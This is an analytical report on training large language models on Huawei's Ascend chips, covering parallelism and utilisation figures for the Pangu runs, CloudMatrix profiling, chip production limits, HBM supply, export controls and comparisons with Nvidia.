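Huawei's Pangu Team reported in *Pangu Ultra* (2025) that it had trained a model with 135 billion parameters on 13.2 trillion tokens. The model is dense, so every token uses every parameter. The cluster had 8,192 NPUs, with eight in each server. Each NPU had 64 gigabytes of memory, which matches the Ascend 910B. It was an ordinary cluster, with links of only 200 gigabits per second between servers.

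The team combined three ways of splitting the work. Tensor parallelism divided each matrix among the eight NPUs of a server, where the links are fastest. Pipeline parallelism divided the 94 layers among eight servers. These 64 NPUs together held one copy of the model, with about 2.1 billion parameters on each. Data parallelism ran 128 copies on different text, for a total of 8 × 8 × 128 = 8,192 NPUs.

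The pipeline caused the first problem. Later stages have nothing to do until the first results arrive, and earlier stages run out of work at the end. With *p* stages and *n* small batches passing through them, the idle share is

(p − 1) / (p − 1 + n).

For most of the run a full batch had 2,048 sequences, so each of the 128 copies of the model received 16. With eight pipeline stages, the idle share is 7/23, or about 30 per cent. Adding more copies increases it because each copy receives fewer sequences. The remedy was to give every NPU six short runs of layers instead of one long one, so that work reaches the last NPU sooner, which reduces the idle share to 7/(7 + 6 × 16), or 6.8 per cent.

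With this change and careful balancing of the stages, the cluster reached a model FLOPS utilisation (MFU) of about 43 per cent. MFU is the share of peak arithmetic that goes into calculations the model needs:

MFU = (operations per token × tokens per second) / (chips × peak per chip).

Utilisation, the share of the machine's computing capacity that does useful work, falls when processors wait or repeat a calculation. Further changes raised it to over 52 per cent. One new kernel splits a matrix multiplication into pieces and sends each finished piece while calculating the next. Another computes attention without building a large table of which tokens may attend to which. The paper gives the improvement as 9 per cent, but it is nine percentage points, or about a fifth more useful work from the same machine.

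The other problem was that very deep models are prone to loss spikes, sudden jumps in error that can do lasting damage. Each layer adds its output to a running total, which can grow out of control. Huawei rescales each output and multiplies it by a factor that starts at *c*/√*L*, where *L* is the number of layers and *c* is a constant. Each output then contributes a variance of about *c*²/*L*. If the outputs are roughly independent, these variances add up to about *c*², however many layers there are. In a small test model with the same 94 layers, dividing by √*L* eliminated the spikes, and the full training run had none.

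The paper gives enough to estimate how long the run took. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, two going forward and four going backward:

6 × (135 × 10<sup>9</sup>) × (13.2 × 10<sup>12</sup>) ≈ 1.07 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations.

The peak per chip has to be assumed. At 390 teraFLOPS, the estimate for a 910B used earlier, and 52 per cent utilisation, the time is

1.07 × 10<sup>25</sup> / (8,192 × 390 × 10<sup>12</sup> × 0.52) ≈ 6.4 million seconds, or about 74 days.

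At 43 per cent, the run would have taken 90 days. If the NPUs were a slower grade of 910B with a peak of 320 teraFLOPS, also an assumption, the run took about 91 days even at 52 per cent. These figures exclude time lost to breakdowns.

In Huawei's own tests, the finished model slightly outscored DeepSeek-R1 on several reasoning benchmarks. Some results from before fine-tuning look suspiciously high. The model scored 97 on RACE-High, a reading test on which none of the three rival models scored above 57, yet it scored far below all of them on DROP, another reading test. The last stage of training included question banks, so the model may have been trained on similar questions. The run is stronger evidence that the cluster could finish a long job than that the model was better than its rivals.

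### Pangu Ultra MoE: a larger model with less work per token

A mixture-of-experts model is harder to train efficiently, because it needs memory for all its parameters but computes with only a few of them for each token. *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025), by the same team, describes one with 718 billion parameters, of which each token uses 39 billion. Each expert layer sends a token to eight of its 256 experts, and to one additional expert that every token uses.

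Huawei chose the model's shape to suit the Ascend 910B chip. The team used a simulator of the chip to compare about 10,000 designs and picked one with 61 layers and a width of 7,680, a multiple of 256 that divides evenly into the DaVinci core's 16-by-16 tiles. The simulator predicted 15.5 seconds for a training step that took 17.2.

The training run used about 6,000 NPUs, with eight-way tensor, 16-way pipeline and four-way expert parallelism. Three problems kept utilisation low:

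- **Communication.** Sending tokens directly to experts in other servers overloaded the slow links. In the new scheme, servers first share their tokens with each other, and each server then distributes them over its fast internal links. By calculating on one batch while transferring another, the team hid 95 per cent of communication time.
- **Memory.** Storing every intermediate result took too much space, and recalculating whole layers took too much time. The team recalculated only selected results and moved some others to the CPU's memory.
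- **Uneven load.** Popular experts made other NPUs wait. The software predicts demand from recent batches and moves experts between NPUs, for a relative gain of about 10 per cent in MFU. The team decided against discarding excess tokens, a common shortcut, because the model would have lost about 8 per cent of them.

MFU rose from 18.9 to 30.0 per cent. By the paper's step-by-step figures, the two largest gains, about 16 per cent each, came from the memory changes and from fixing the CPUs' delays in issuing work to the NPUs. Overlapping communication gained 11 per cent and fused kernels 6 per cent.

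The cluster processed 1.46 million tokens per second, at which rate Pangu Ultra's 13.2 trillion tokens would take 105 days. This throughput can also be used to check the reported MFU of 30.0 per cent. Six operations per token for each of 39 billion parameters gives 57 teraFLOPS per NPU. If that is 30 per cent of the peak, the peak is only 190 teraFLOPS, about half the estimate for a 910B. The calculation leaves out the comparisons between tokens in attention, which explains some of the gap, and Huawei may also have assumed a lower peak. The reported MFU is therefore only a rough basis for comparison with other clusters.

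### Where the time goes on CloudMatrix 384

Both Pangu papers describe ordinary clusters. The most detailed account of training on the newer supernode is *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), by a team at the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute. The team further trained DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a mixture-of-experts model with 1.6 trillion parameters, on operations research problems such as scheduling and transport. This post-training adjusts every parameter but uses far less text than training from scratch.

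With the published open-source settings, MFU was only 11.67 per cent. The team measured the time that the chips spent on each kind of work:

| Work | Seconds | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Combining results for tensor and data parallelism | 19.71 | 25.2% |
| Passing results along the pipeline, including waiting | 14.95 | 19.2% |
| Sending tokens to experts and back | 5.91 | 7.6% |
| Other communication | 0.18 | 0.2% |
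| Calculation and the rest (by subtraction) | about 37.3 | 47.8% |

The low figure for expert traffic is good evidence that Huawei's network handles this traffic well. Nvidia's *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) reports that the same kind of traffic takes up to 60 per cent of training time for DeepSeek-V3 when experts are spread over several ordinary servers and the transfers are not optimised. The models and set-ups differ, but the gap is wide. Fast links did little to speed up the pipeline, where much of the time was spent waiting for an earlier stage to finish.

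Calculation was inefficient too. One training step launched 206,503 kernels, of which 58 per cent finished in under 20 microseconds. Converting numbers between formats took 40,063 launches and 6 per cent of calculation time. The most time-consuming kernel, the backward pass of DeepSeek's sparse attention, took 17 per cent. Sparse attention compares each token with only selected parts of the text, and the kernel spent most of its time fetching those parts. The parts selected for neighbouring tokens are almost the same, but the kernel fetched them again for every token.

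The team reduced tensor parallelism in the attention layers from four-way to two-way, which cut communication, and kept the optimiser's data in CPU memory when the chips were not using it. It also merged chains of small kernels, making one common function 8.9 times as fast. An AI agent called AuraKernel rewrote other kernels, testing each version on the chip. It made the worst attention kernel about 1.2 times as fast and a badly written normalisation kernel 11.9 times as fast. Together the changes raised MFU to 34.22 per cent, almost three times what the published settings had achieved.

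### Using the shared memory pool

*HyperOffload* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Huawei, uses a supernode's shared memory pool to store data that does not fit beside the processor. Timing is the main difficulty, because a chip has to wait if it requests data too late, and the data takes up scarce memory beside the processor if it arrives too early. When the team left the timing to software that reacts during the run, a job that had taken 5.5 seconds took 15.

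HyperOffload makes each transfer an explicit operation in MindSpore's graph, so the compiler can determine when each piece of data will next be needed and schedule its return while the chip is busy with other work. In a test with long prompts, peak memory use on the chip fell from 61.2 to 45.0 gigabytes and the maximum text length rose from 71,000 to 123,000 tokens. In an unfavourable configuration, generating each token took 25 per cent longer.

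The results for training are weaker. At the measured bandwidth of 33.6 gigabytes per second between chip and pool, an 8-billion-parameter model trained no faster than with the best conventional settings. Gains of 5.7 to 21.5 per cent appeared only when Liu and colleagues emulated a faster connection of 40 to 70 gigabytes per second. They used a single server with eight NPUs. Their DeepSeek-V3 training test showed gains of 2 to 12 per cent, but it must have used a reduced version of the model, since the full one needs about ten times that server's memory. They have not yet shown that the pool speeds up training across a whole supernode.

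### Utilisation compared with Nvidia

The 910B and 910C have no FP8 mode, so their training results should be compared with Nvidia's BF16 results. Nvidia reports teraFLOPS per chip, so the percentages below for its chips assume BF16 peaks of 989 teraFLOPS for the H100 and 2,500 for the GB200.

| Mixture-of-experts model | Chip | Useful teraFLOPS per chip | MFU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangu Ultra MoE | Ascend 910B | 57 to 117 (estimate) | 30% |
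| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, post-training | Ascend 910C | up to 267 (estimate) | 34% |
| Qwen3-235B | Nvidia H100 | 320 | 32% (derived) |
| Qwen3-235B | Nvidia GB200 | 750 | 30% (derived) |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Nvidia GB200 | 857 | 34% (derived) |

After enough tuning, Ascend seems to use about the same share of its peak performance as Nvidia does, although the models tested differ and Nvidia's tests forced an even load across the experts, which real training does not have. Because the 910C has a lower peak, the GB200 still does at least three times as much useful arithmetic per chip. Switching to FP8 raises the GB200's DeepSeek-V3 result by a further 22 per cent.

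### Keeping a long run going

MFU covers only the time the machine is running. In a large cluster, some part fails every few hours, which usually stops the whole job. Operators therefore save the model's state at intervals as checkpoints and restart from the last one.

Meta's experience with Nvidia chips gives a sense of scale. It counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s. If Ascend chips failed equally often, a cluster of 8,192 would stop about every six hours. A standard approximation puts the best interval between checkpoints at

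√(2 × time to save × average time between failures).

If saving takes one minute, again an assumption, the best interval between saves is about 27 minutes. Saving and repeating lost work would then take up roughly 7 per cent of the run, on top of the time needed to find and replace faulty parts. For Pangu Ultra, that would add five days or more.

Little has been published on how Ascend handles failures. The Pangu papers concentrate on utilisation and numerical stability. HyperOffload lists recovery as a use for pooled memory but gives results only for training and inference. The Shenzhen team trained the smaller DeepSeek-V4-Flash for 800 steps, saving a checkpoint every 200 steps, with no skipped steps or invalid numbers. That run used 128 NPUs (64 chips if each die counts as one NPU) and at most 0.84 billion tokens, so it provides little evidence of how reliably thousands of chips would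 run for months.

### What outside developers have found

Several Chinese companies say they have trained models from scratch on Ascend. China Telecom made this claim about TeleChat2-115B in 2024, and the AI company Zhipu made it about GLM-Image, an image generator, in January 2026. The speech-technology company iFlytek says it trains its Spark models on a computing platform it built with Huawei. iFlytek and Zhipu are under US trade restrictions, which gives them a reason to make Ascend work and to advertise it. The models suggest that companies other than Huawei can complete a training run on Ascend, but they don't show how much time or help from Huawei the runs took.

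In July 2025, an anonymous group called HonestAGI alleged that Pangu Pro MoE, a smaller model that Huawei had just released, was derived from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 14B. The group compared how widely the attention parameters vary from layer to layer in the two models and reported a correlation of 0.927. Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied building on another company's model and said that it had followed the licences of the open-source code it used. The correlation is suggestive but does not prove copying, since models with similar designs and training methods can show similar patterns. If the allegation were true, Pangu Pro MoE would be poor evidence of training from scratch on Ascend, but the correlation has no bearing on the measured speed of the Pangu Ultra clusters.

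The most damaging report came in August 2025, when people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that DeepSeek had tried to train its next model on Ascend and had failed to complete a successful run, even with Huawei engineers on site. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training and used Ascend for inference. The sources blamed unstable operation, slow links between chips and weak software. They are anonymous, but their account deserves more weight than an ordinary customer's complaint because DeepSeek was a skilled team with direct help from the manufacturer.

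In a July 2026 field study, Yu, at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen, describes such software trouble in detail. The study covers inference, not training, on one server with 16 Ascend devices. Yu ran two versions of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, one to grade other models' answers and one that could read images. Getting them to work took 12 changes to the source code of vLLM-Ascend, the program that serves models on these chips. Some features worked alone but failed in combination. One fault corrupted the output without an error message, but only when the model was split into pipeline stages.

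Under sustained load the chips sometimes stopped with memory-address errors that Yu could not trace, so a separate program checked the service every 30 seconds and restarted it when necessary. Both models eventually worked correctly, and Yu concludes that engineering time costs more than the hardware. Most of the 12 defects would not affect training, because it does not use vLLM-Ascend. The address errors are more worrying because they came from compiled kernels, and training also relies on CANN's kernels. But Yu deliberately chose difficult models, and expects later versions to fix several of the faults.

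DeepSeek has since begun developing software for Ascend itself. On 30 September 2026 it published components for calculation and communication on the chips, according to 罗夏 (2026) in *华为AI芯片，不够卖了*, an article on the Chinese news site Huxiu. One of them, TileKernels, offers the same Python interface on Nvidia and Ascend chips, and DeepGEMM-Ascend keeps the interface of DeepSeek's existing library for matrix multiplication. Developers can therefore keep more of their code when they change chips, though they still have to tune and test each model. DeepSeek thanked Huawei for technical support with TileKernels. The release shows that DeepSeek is still investing in Ascend a year after the reported failure, but not that it has trained a large model on the chips.

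## How many chips Huawei can make, and how they compare with Nvidia's

### The export rules

DeepSeek's libraries make Ascend easier to use, but many customers cannot buy as many chips as they want. A large part of the reason is US export controls, which the Commerce Department has tightened in steps since 2019.

| Date | Rule | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| May 2019 | Entity listing of Huawei | US companies need a licence to supply Huawei |
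| 2020 | Licence requirement for foreign factories that use US technology | TSMC stops making Huawei's chips |
| From October 2022 | Limits on chipmaking tools | SMIC cannot buy the equipment for denser chips |
| December 2024 | Limits on HBM sales to China | Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron cannot supply HBM on its own |
| January 2025 | Stricter checks by foundries | A foundry must presume that an advanced chip is a restricted AI chip unless it has grounds to think otherwise |
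| May 2025 | Guidance on Ascend | Users of the 910B, 910C or 910D risk breaking US law |
| November 2026 | Remote access | Data centres need a licence for advanced chips that they rent to Chinese companies on a large scale |

The 2020 rule forced Huawei to move production to mainland China, according to Caixin Global (2025). In their May 2025 guidance, US authorities assume that foundries made the Ascend chips with US technology and without a licence. The guidance mainly deters buyers outside China, since the authorities can do little about Chinese companies that use the chips inside China.

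Commerce filed the newest rule on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. BIS (2026), the Commerce bureau in charge of export controls, says the rule is meant to stop companies from getting round those controls by renting chips in third countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operand. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. Data centres above the threshold that already serve Chinese companies have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also gives foundries fewer ways to show that a chip is harmless. Its main effect on Ascend will probably be higher demand, as Chinese companies lose access to Nvidia chips abroad.

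### Two limits on production

Huawei needs both compute dies and memory for every chip, so its output is the smaller of two numbers:

- (wafers × dies per wafer × yield) / dies per chip
- HBM stacks / stacks per chip

Yield is the share of dies that work. SMIC's yield is low partly because it has no extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which print with light at a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. It uses deep ultraviolet light at 193 nanometres, which is too coarse to print the densest layers of a 7-nanometre-class chip in one exposure. SMIC therefore builds up each of these layers from several sparser patterns. Each extra pattern takes time and must line up with the others, and a misalignment can ruin the die. Tom's Hardware cites a JP Morgan estimate of about eight months from blank wafer to finished Ascend chip, compared with about three at TSMC for a similar process.

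Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, illustrates the effect of die size by assuming a 70 per cent yield for a phone chip of 137 square millimetres. If defects fall at random, yield is e<sup>−AD</sup>, where *A* is die area and *D* is defect density, so the assumed yield implies 0.26 defects per square centimetre. At that density, 35 per cent of the Ascend 950's 400-square-millimetre dies would work, compared with 18 per cent of the 910C's 665-square-millimetre dies.

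A standard wafer has room for about 143 of the smaller dies. Suppose SMIC gives Huawei 10,000 wafers a month for the 950DT. The limit from dies is then

(120,000 × 143 × 0.35) / 2 ≈ 3.0 million chips a year.

Epoch AI expects the Chinese memory makers CXMT and XMC to supply enough HBM in 2026 for 240,000 of these chips in their 96-gigabyte version. Each has four stacks, so the limit from memory is

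960,000 / 4 = 240,000 chips.

Memory limits production far more than the supply of dies does. SMIC could make the dies for 240,000 chips from about 9,600 wafers, less than one month's supply in this example. The output per wafer may also explain why Huawei chose smaller dies for the 950. One wafer yields about 25 of the new chips but only seven 910Cs, so it provides about 2.5 times as much BF16 arithmetic, even though each new chip is slower in BF16.

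### Stockpiled dies and memory

Until 2026, foreign parts kept production well above these limits. Epoch AI says that in 2024 Huawei bought about $500 million of 7-nanometre wafers from TSMC through Sophgo, a Chinese chip company. Sophgo has denied doing business with Huawei. Wccftech's *China's Huawei Can Make ~750,000 Advanced AI Chips Despite US Sanctions* cites the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, whose government sources counted more than 2 million TSMC dies. Each 910C uses two dies, so 2 million would make 750,000 chips if 75 per cent survived packaging. SemiAnalysis counted over 2.9 million dies, according to The Decoder. At an assumed $10,000 a wafer, $500 million would buy 50,000 wafers, so the lower count implies 40 good dies per wafer and the higher count 58. Either is possible, since a wafer holds about 80 dies of this size.

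Chinese companies also bought about 13 million HBM stacks before the December 2024 rule took effect. Epoch AI assumes that 80 per cent of these, or 10.4 million, went to Huawei and that a fifth of the memory is lost in packaging. Huawei's production up to the end of 2025 would have used 7.6 million stacks. After packaging losses, the remaining 2.8 million would be enough for 280,000 910Cs, at eight stacks each. Epoch AI expects the stock to run out in 2026. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) were already calling HBM the bottleneck in September 2025, in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*.

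### Estimates of output

Outsiders have published very different figures. Some count dies and others chips, and some describe a plan instead of actual production.

On 12 June 2025, Commerce Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler told a House committee that Huawei's capacity for the year was "at or below 200,000" chips, as quoted in *Huawei's Advanced AI Chip Capacity Assessed at Only 200,000/Year*. He added that this should not give Americans a false sense of security. RCR Wireless' *Huawei to double output of Ascend AI chips* summarises Bloomberg's September report on Huawei's plans for 2026.

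| Date of estimate | Source | Year covered | Amount | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | US Commerce Department | 2025 | at most 200,000 chips | undisclosed |
| September 2025 | SemiAnalysis | 2025 | 805,000 chips | supply chain, including stockpiled dies |
| September 2025 | Bloomberg | 2026 | 600,000 910Cs; up to 1.6 million dies in all | Huawei's reported plans |
| September 2026 | Epoch AI | 2026 | 1.5 million chips | memory supply and reported plans |

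The Commerce figure is the outlier for 2025. In the notes to its chip sales data, Epoch AI suggests that the department may have counted only chips made entirely in China. That would explain much of the gap, since most other estimates include chips with TSMC dies. In the same notes, Epoch estimates 2025 output at about 600,000 910Cs and 200,000 910Bs, relying mainly on SemiAnalysis.

Epoch AI's figure of 1.5 million chips for 2026 consists of 750,000 950PRs, 430,000 910Cs and 320,000 950DTs. Each chip has two compute dies, so they would need 3 million dies, almost twice Bloomberg's figure. If Bloomberg's dies are all of the older, larger size, the difference in total die area is only about a third.

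The estimate is probably too high. It matches the 1.5 million chips in a Wall Street Journal report, but that figure was Huawei's own expectation, and the 750,000 950PRs also come from a reported plan. In September, Xu said that the 950PR was not yet on sale in large numbers, according to 罗夏, and the 950DT may not arrive in volume before 2027. Without the 950DTs, the total falls to 1.18 million. Huawei's expected revenue also suggests a lower total. Tom's Hardware reports that Huawei expects $12 billion from AI chips in 2026, which is $8,000 per chip if it sells 1.5 million. Even the cheaper 950, the 950PR, cost about $8,700 at the start of the year. Chips that Huawei keeps for its own cloud may explain part of the difference.

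Huawei's deployment figures are a weaker test. AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026) reports that the company has shipped more than 1,000 supernodes to over 370 customers. If they were all 910C machines with the full 384 chips, they would hold about 384,000 chips, or 59 per cent of the 650,000 910Cs in Epoch AI's data by the end of 2025. The other 910Cs could be in ordinary servers. But Huawei did not say how many chips the supernodes contain, and 384,000 chips delivered over nearly two years would not rule out the Commerce figure either.

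Satellite images provide an independent check on the number of supernodes Huawei says it has shipped. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, estimate that the company's campus in Inner Mongolia has up to 286 megawatts for AI computing. At SemiAnalysis's estimate of 559 kilowatts per supernode, that could power about 510 CloudMatrix supernodes, with 196,000 chips in total. This one site could therefore power about half the number Huawei says it has shipped, so the company's count is believable. But the campus has only about 7 per cent of the computing power of Colossus 2, the largest American AI data centre.

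### The shortage in 2026

Liang (2026) reported in *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China* that the 910C had sold out in China by late August. In September Xu said that supply was far below domestic demand and urged suppliers to produce more, faster. Shilov (2026) reported in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* that Huawei had put off its plan to sell the chips worldwide.

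Quoted prices for a 950DT card also rose by 20 to 50 per cent in two months, to at least 250,000 yuan (about $36,000), according to a Reuters report cited by 罗夏. The 950PR went from about 60,000 yuan to over 80,000. Reuters' sources blamed the cost of HBM. Huawei's phones also compete with Ascend for SMIC's advanced capacity, though Yu Chengdong, who runs the phone business, says it has enough for its current plans.

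Huawei has not said who makes the HBM it designed for the 950. Tom's Hardware names CXMT as Huawei's partner. Epoch AI suspects that the 950PR's memory is closer to LPDDR, the cheaper kind found in phones, because a purported photograph shows the modules too far from the compute dies for HBM. Some reports say that CXMT has begun mass production of HBM, but *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (Downing, 2026) said in late November that no Chinese maker was producing HBM in volume. Both accounts may be true if CXMT's first production runs are small, but in that case Huawei could not reach Epoch AI's figure of 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM in 2026.

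Huawei's next generation of chips may depend on foreign memory again. The Information reported that Huawei had told some customers that the Ascend 960DT would run largely on Samsung and SK Hynix HBM, and had asked some to find the memory themselves. *Huawei tells some clients to source their own HBM, report says* (Stan, 2026) describes how smugglers get HBM into China. Export rules classify a chip package by its processor, so smugglers attach HBM to a processor too weak to fall under the ban. Workshops in China then melt the solder to remove the memory, which cracks many of the stacks.

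A broker said the price of one HBM3E unit had risen from several hundred dollars to about $4,000 in a year. The Ascend 960 has 288 gigabytes of memory, so if a unit holds 36 gigabytes, each chip would need about $32,000 worth at that price. The report relies on anonymous dealers and gives no volumes. Samsung and SK Hynix say they comply with the rules.

Huawei is also developing a denser HBM design. TechNode's *Huawei plans to unveil HBM design to challenge Samsung and SK hynix* (2026) reports that, at a conference in February 2027, Huawei will present HBM with twice as many data connections per unit of area as current Korean products. It is not known how close the design is to production.

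### Ascend and Nvidia, chip by chip

| Chip | 8-bit, teraFLOPS | 4-bit, teraFLOPS | Memory, GB | Bandwidth, TB/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C | about 1,560 (INT8) | none | 128 | 3.2 |
| Ascend 950DT | 1,000 | 2,000 | 144 | 4.0 |
| Nvidia H100 (2022) | 1,979 | none | 80 | 3.35 |
| Nvidia H200 (2024) | 1,979 | none | 141 | 4.8 |
| Nvidia B300 (2025) | 4,500 | 13,500 | 288 | 8.0 |
| Nvidia Rubin (2026) | 17,500 | 35,000 | 288 | 22 |

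On paper, Huawei's 910C is close to Nvidia's H100, while the 950DT has half the H100's 8-bit speed. The common claim that Nvidia is seven times ahead is based on the 4-bit speeds of the B300 and the 950. The B300 is 4.5 times as fast as the 950 in 8-bit arithmetic and has twice the memory bandwidth. Nvidia's Rubin is 17.5 times as fast as the 950 in 4-bit arithmetic.

Actual performance is harder to compare. DeepSeek researchers found in early 2025 that the 910C performed 60 per cent as well as an H100 in inference, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank. In the CloudMatrix tests, on a system that Huawei had helped to tune, the 910C came much closer to the H100 in decode. A customer's results probably depend heavily on how much engineering goes into the software.

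Price adds to Huawei's disadvantage. Epoch AI assumed $20,000 for a 950DT and $40,000 for a B300, which made them equal in memory bandwidth per dollar. If the 950DT instead costs $36,000, as quoted in September, the B300 offers 1.8 times as much bandwidth per dollar and six times as much 4-bit arithmetic. This difference matters little to a Chinese company that cannot legally buy a B300.

According to Somala and Bye (2026) in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Huawei's updated roadmap aims for seven times the performance over two generations. But they expect Huawei to stay about four years behind Nvidia until 2030, when the first Ascend with LogicFolding is due. Nvidia reportedly plans to stack its own, denser logic dies in 2028.

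### The dispute over export controls

Supporters of the controls point to total computing power. Epoch AI converts Huawei's 1.5 million chips into 880,000 H100-equivalents and Nvidia's expected 5.9 million into 23 million, which puts Huawei at less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's total. In testimony to the Senate Banking Committee, Feith (2026) cited a lower estimate from the Institute for Progress, another think tank, of 62,000 to 160,000 B300-equivalents from Huawei in 2026, compared with 6.89 million from the United States. Epoch AI's figure for Huawei would be about 390,000 B300s if converted by 8-bit speed. The two estimates therefore differ by a factor of more than two, but both put Huawei far behind.

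Epoch AI does not expect more memory to close the gap soon. With Chinese HBM alone, Huawei would produce about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, roughly 1 per cent of Nvidia's output. Smuggling in ten times as much HBM as Chinese makers supply would raise its share to only 11 per cent. Measured by memory bandwidth, which matters more for generating answers, Huawei's share with Chinese HBM alone would be 3.2 per cent.

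Critics reply that the controls have given Huawei a protected home market. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said of his company's market share, "In China, we have now dropped to zero". Nvidia told investors in August 2026 that its exclusion was helping competitors win customers and developers. *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market*, in Tom's Hardware, reports that analysts expect Chinese suppliers to take nearly all of the Chinese market. Developers who move to Ascend find faults in it and write software for it, which makes it easier for the next customer to switch.

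Xu said in September that, by the figures Huawei could collect, Ascend had probably passed Nvidia in China. He gave no market shares and did not explain how Huawei had counted. The claim is very plausible for current legal sales. H200 sales to China under US licences brought in less than 1 per cent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the quarter to July 2026, or under $890 million. That is fewer than 35,000 chips at about $25,600 each, Epoch AI's estimate of the average H100 and H200 price in 2025.

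Nvidia still has a strong position among the chips already in use in China. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China bought about 1.5 million H20s, which Nvidia designed to meet earlier export limits. The H20 is slow at arithmetic but has 4 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth. Together, the H20s have about twice the memory bandwidth of all the Ascends in Epoch AI's estimates for 2024 and 2025, but less than a third of those Ascends' arithmetic capacity. Nvidia chips that were smuggled in or are rented abroad would add to Nvidia's share.

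The two sides also disagree about selling the H200 to China. A letter from the House Select Committee on China (2025) quotes a report that White House officials considered CloudMatrix 384 as good as Nvidia's NVL72 when they approved the sales. If they were right, a ban would achieve little. But Huawei's machine uses far more chips and power, and the Council on Foreign Relations argues that the H200 is much better for training than anything else available in China. About 880,000 H200s would equal Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's entire 2026 output.

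Because Huawei already sells all the chips it can make, keeping Nvidia out cannot raise Ascend production much in the next year or two. The supporters therefore have a strong case about China's total computing power in that period. The critics' case is stronger over the longer term, since Huawei can invest its higher revenue in factories and memory, and developers' work on its software accumulates. Epoch AI accepts that this software work could make the chips more useful than their specifications suggest, but Chinese AI companies still choose Nvidia when they can get it. Even in Epoch AI's optimistic scenario for Chinese memory, with 18 times as many wafers for HBM by the end of 2030 as at the end of 2026, Huawei would make only 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. Nvidia is expected to make nearly 100 million in 2028.
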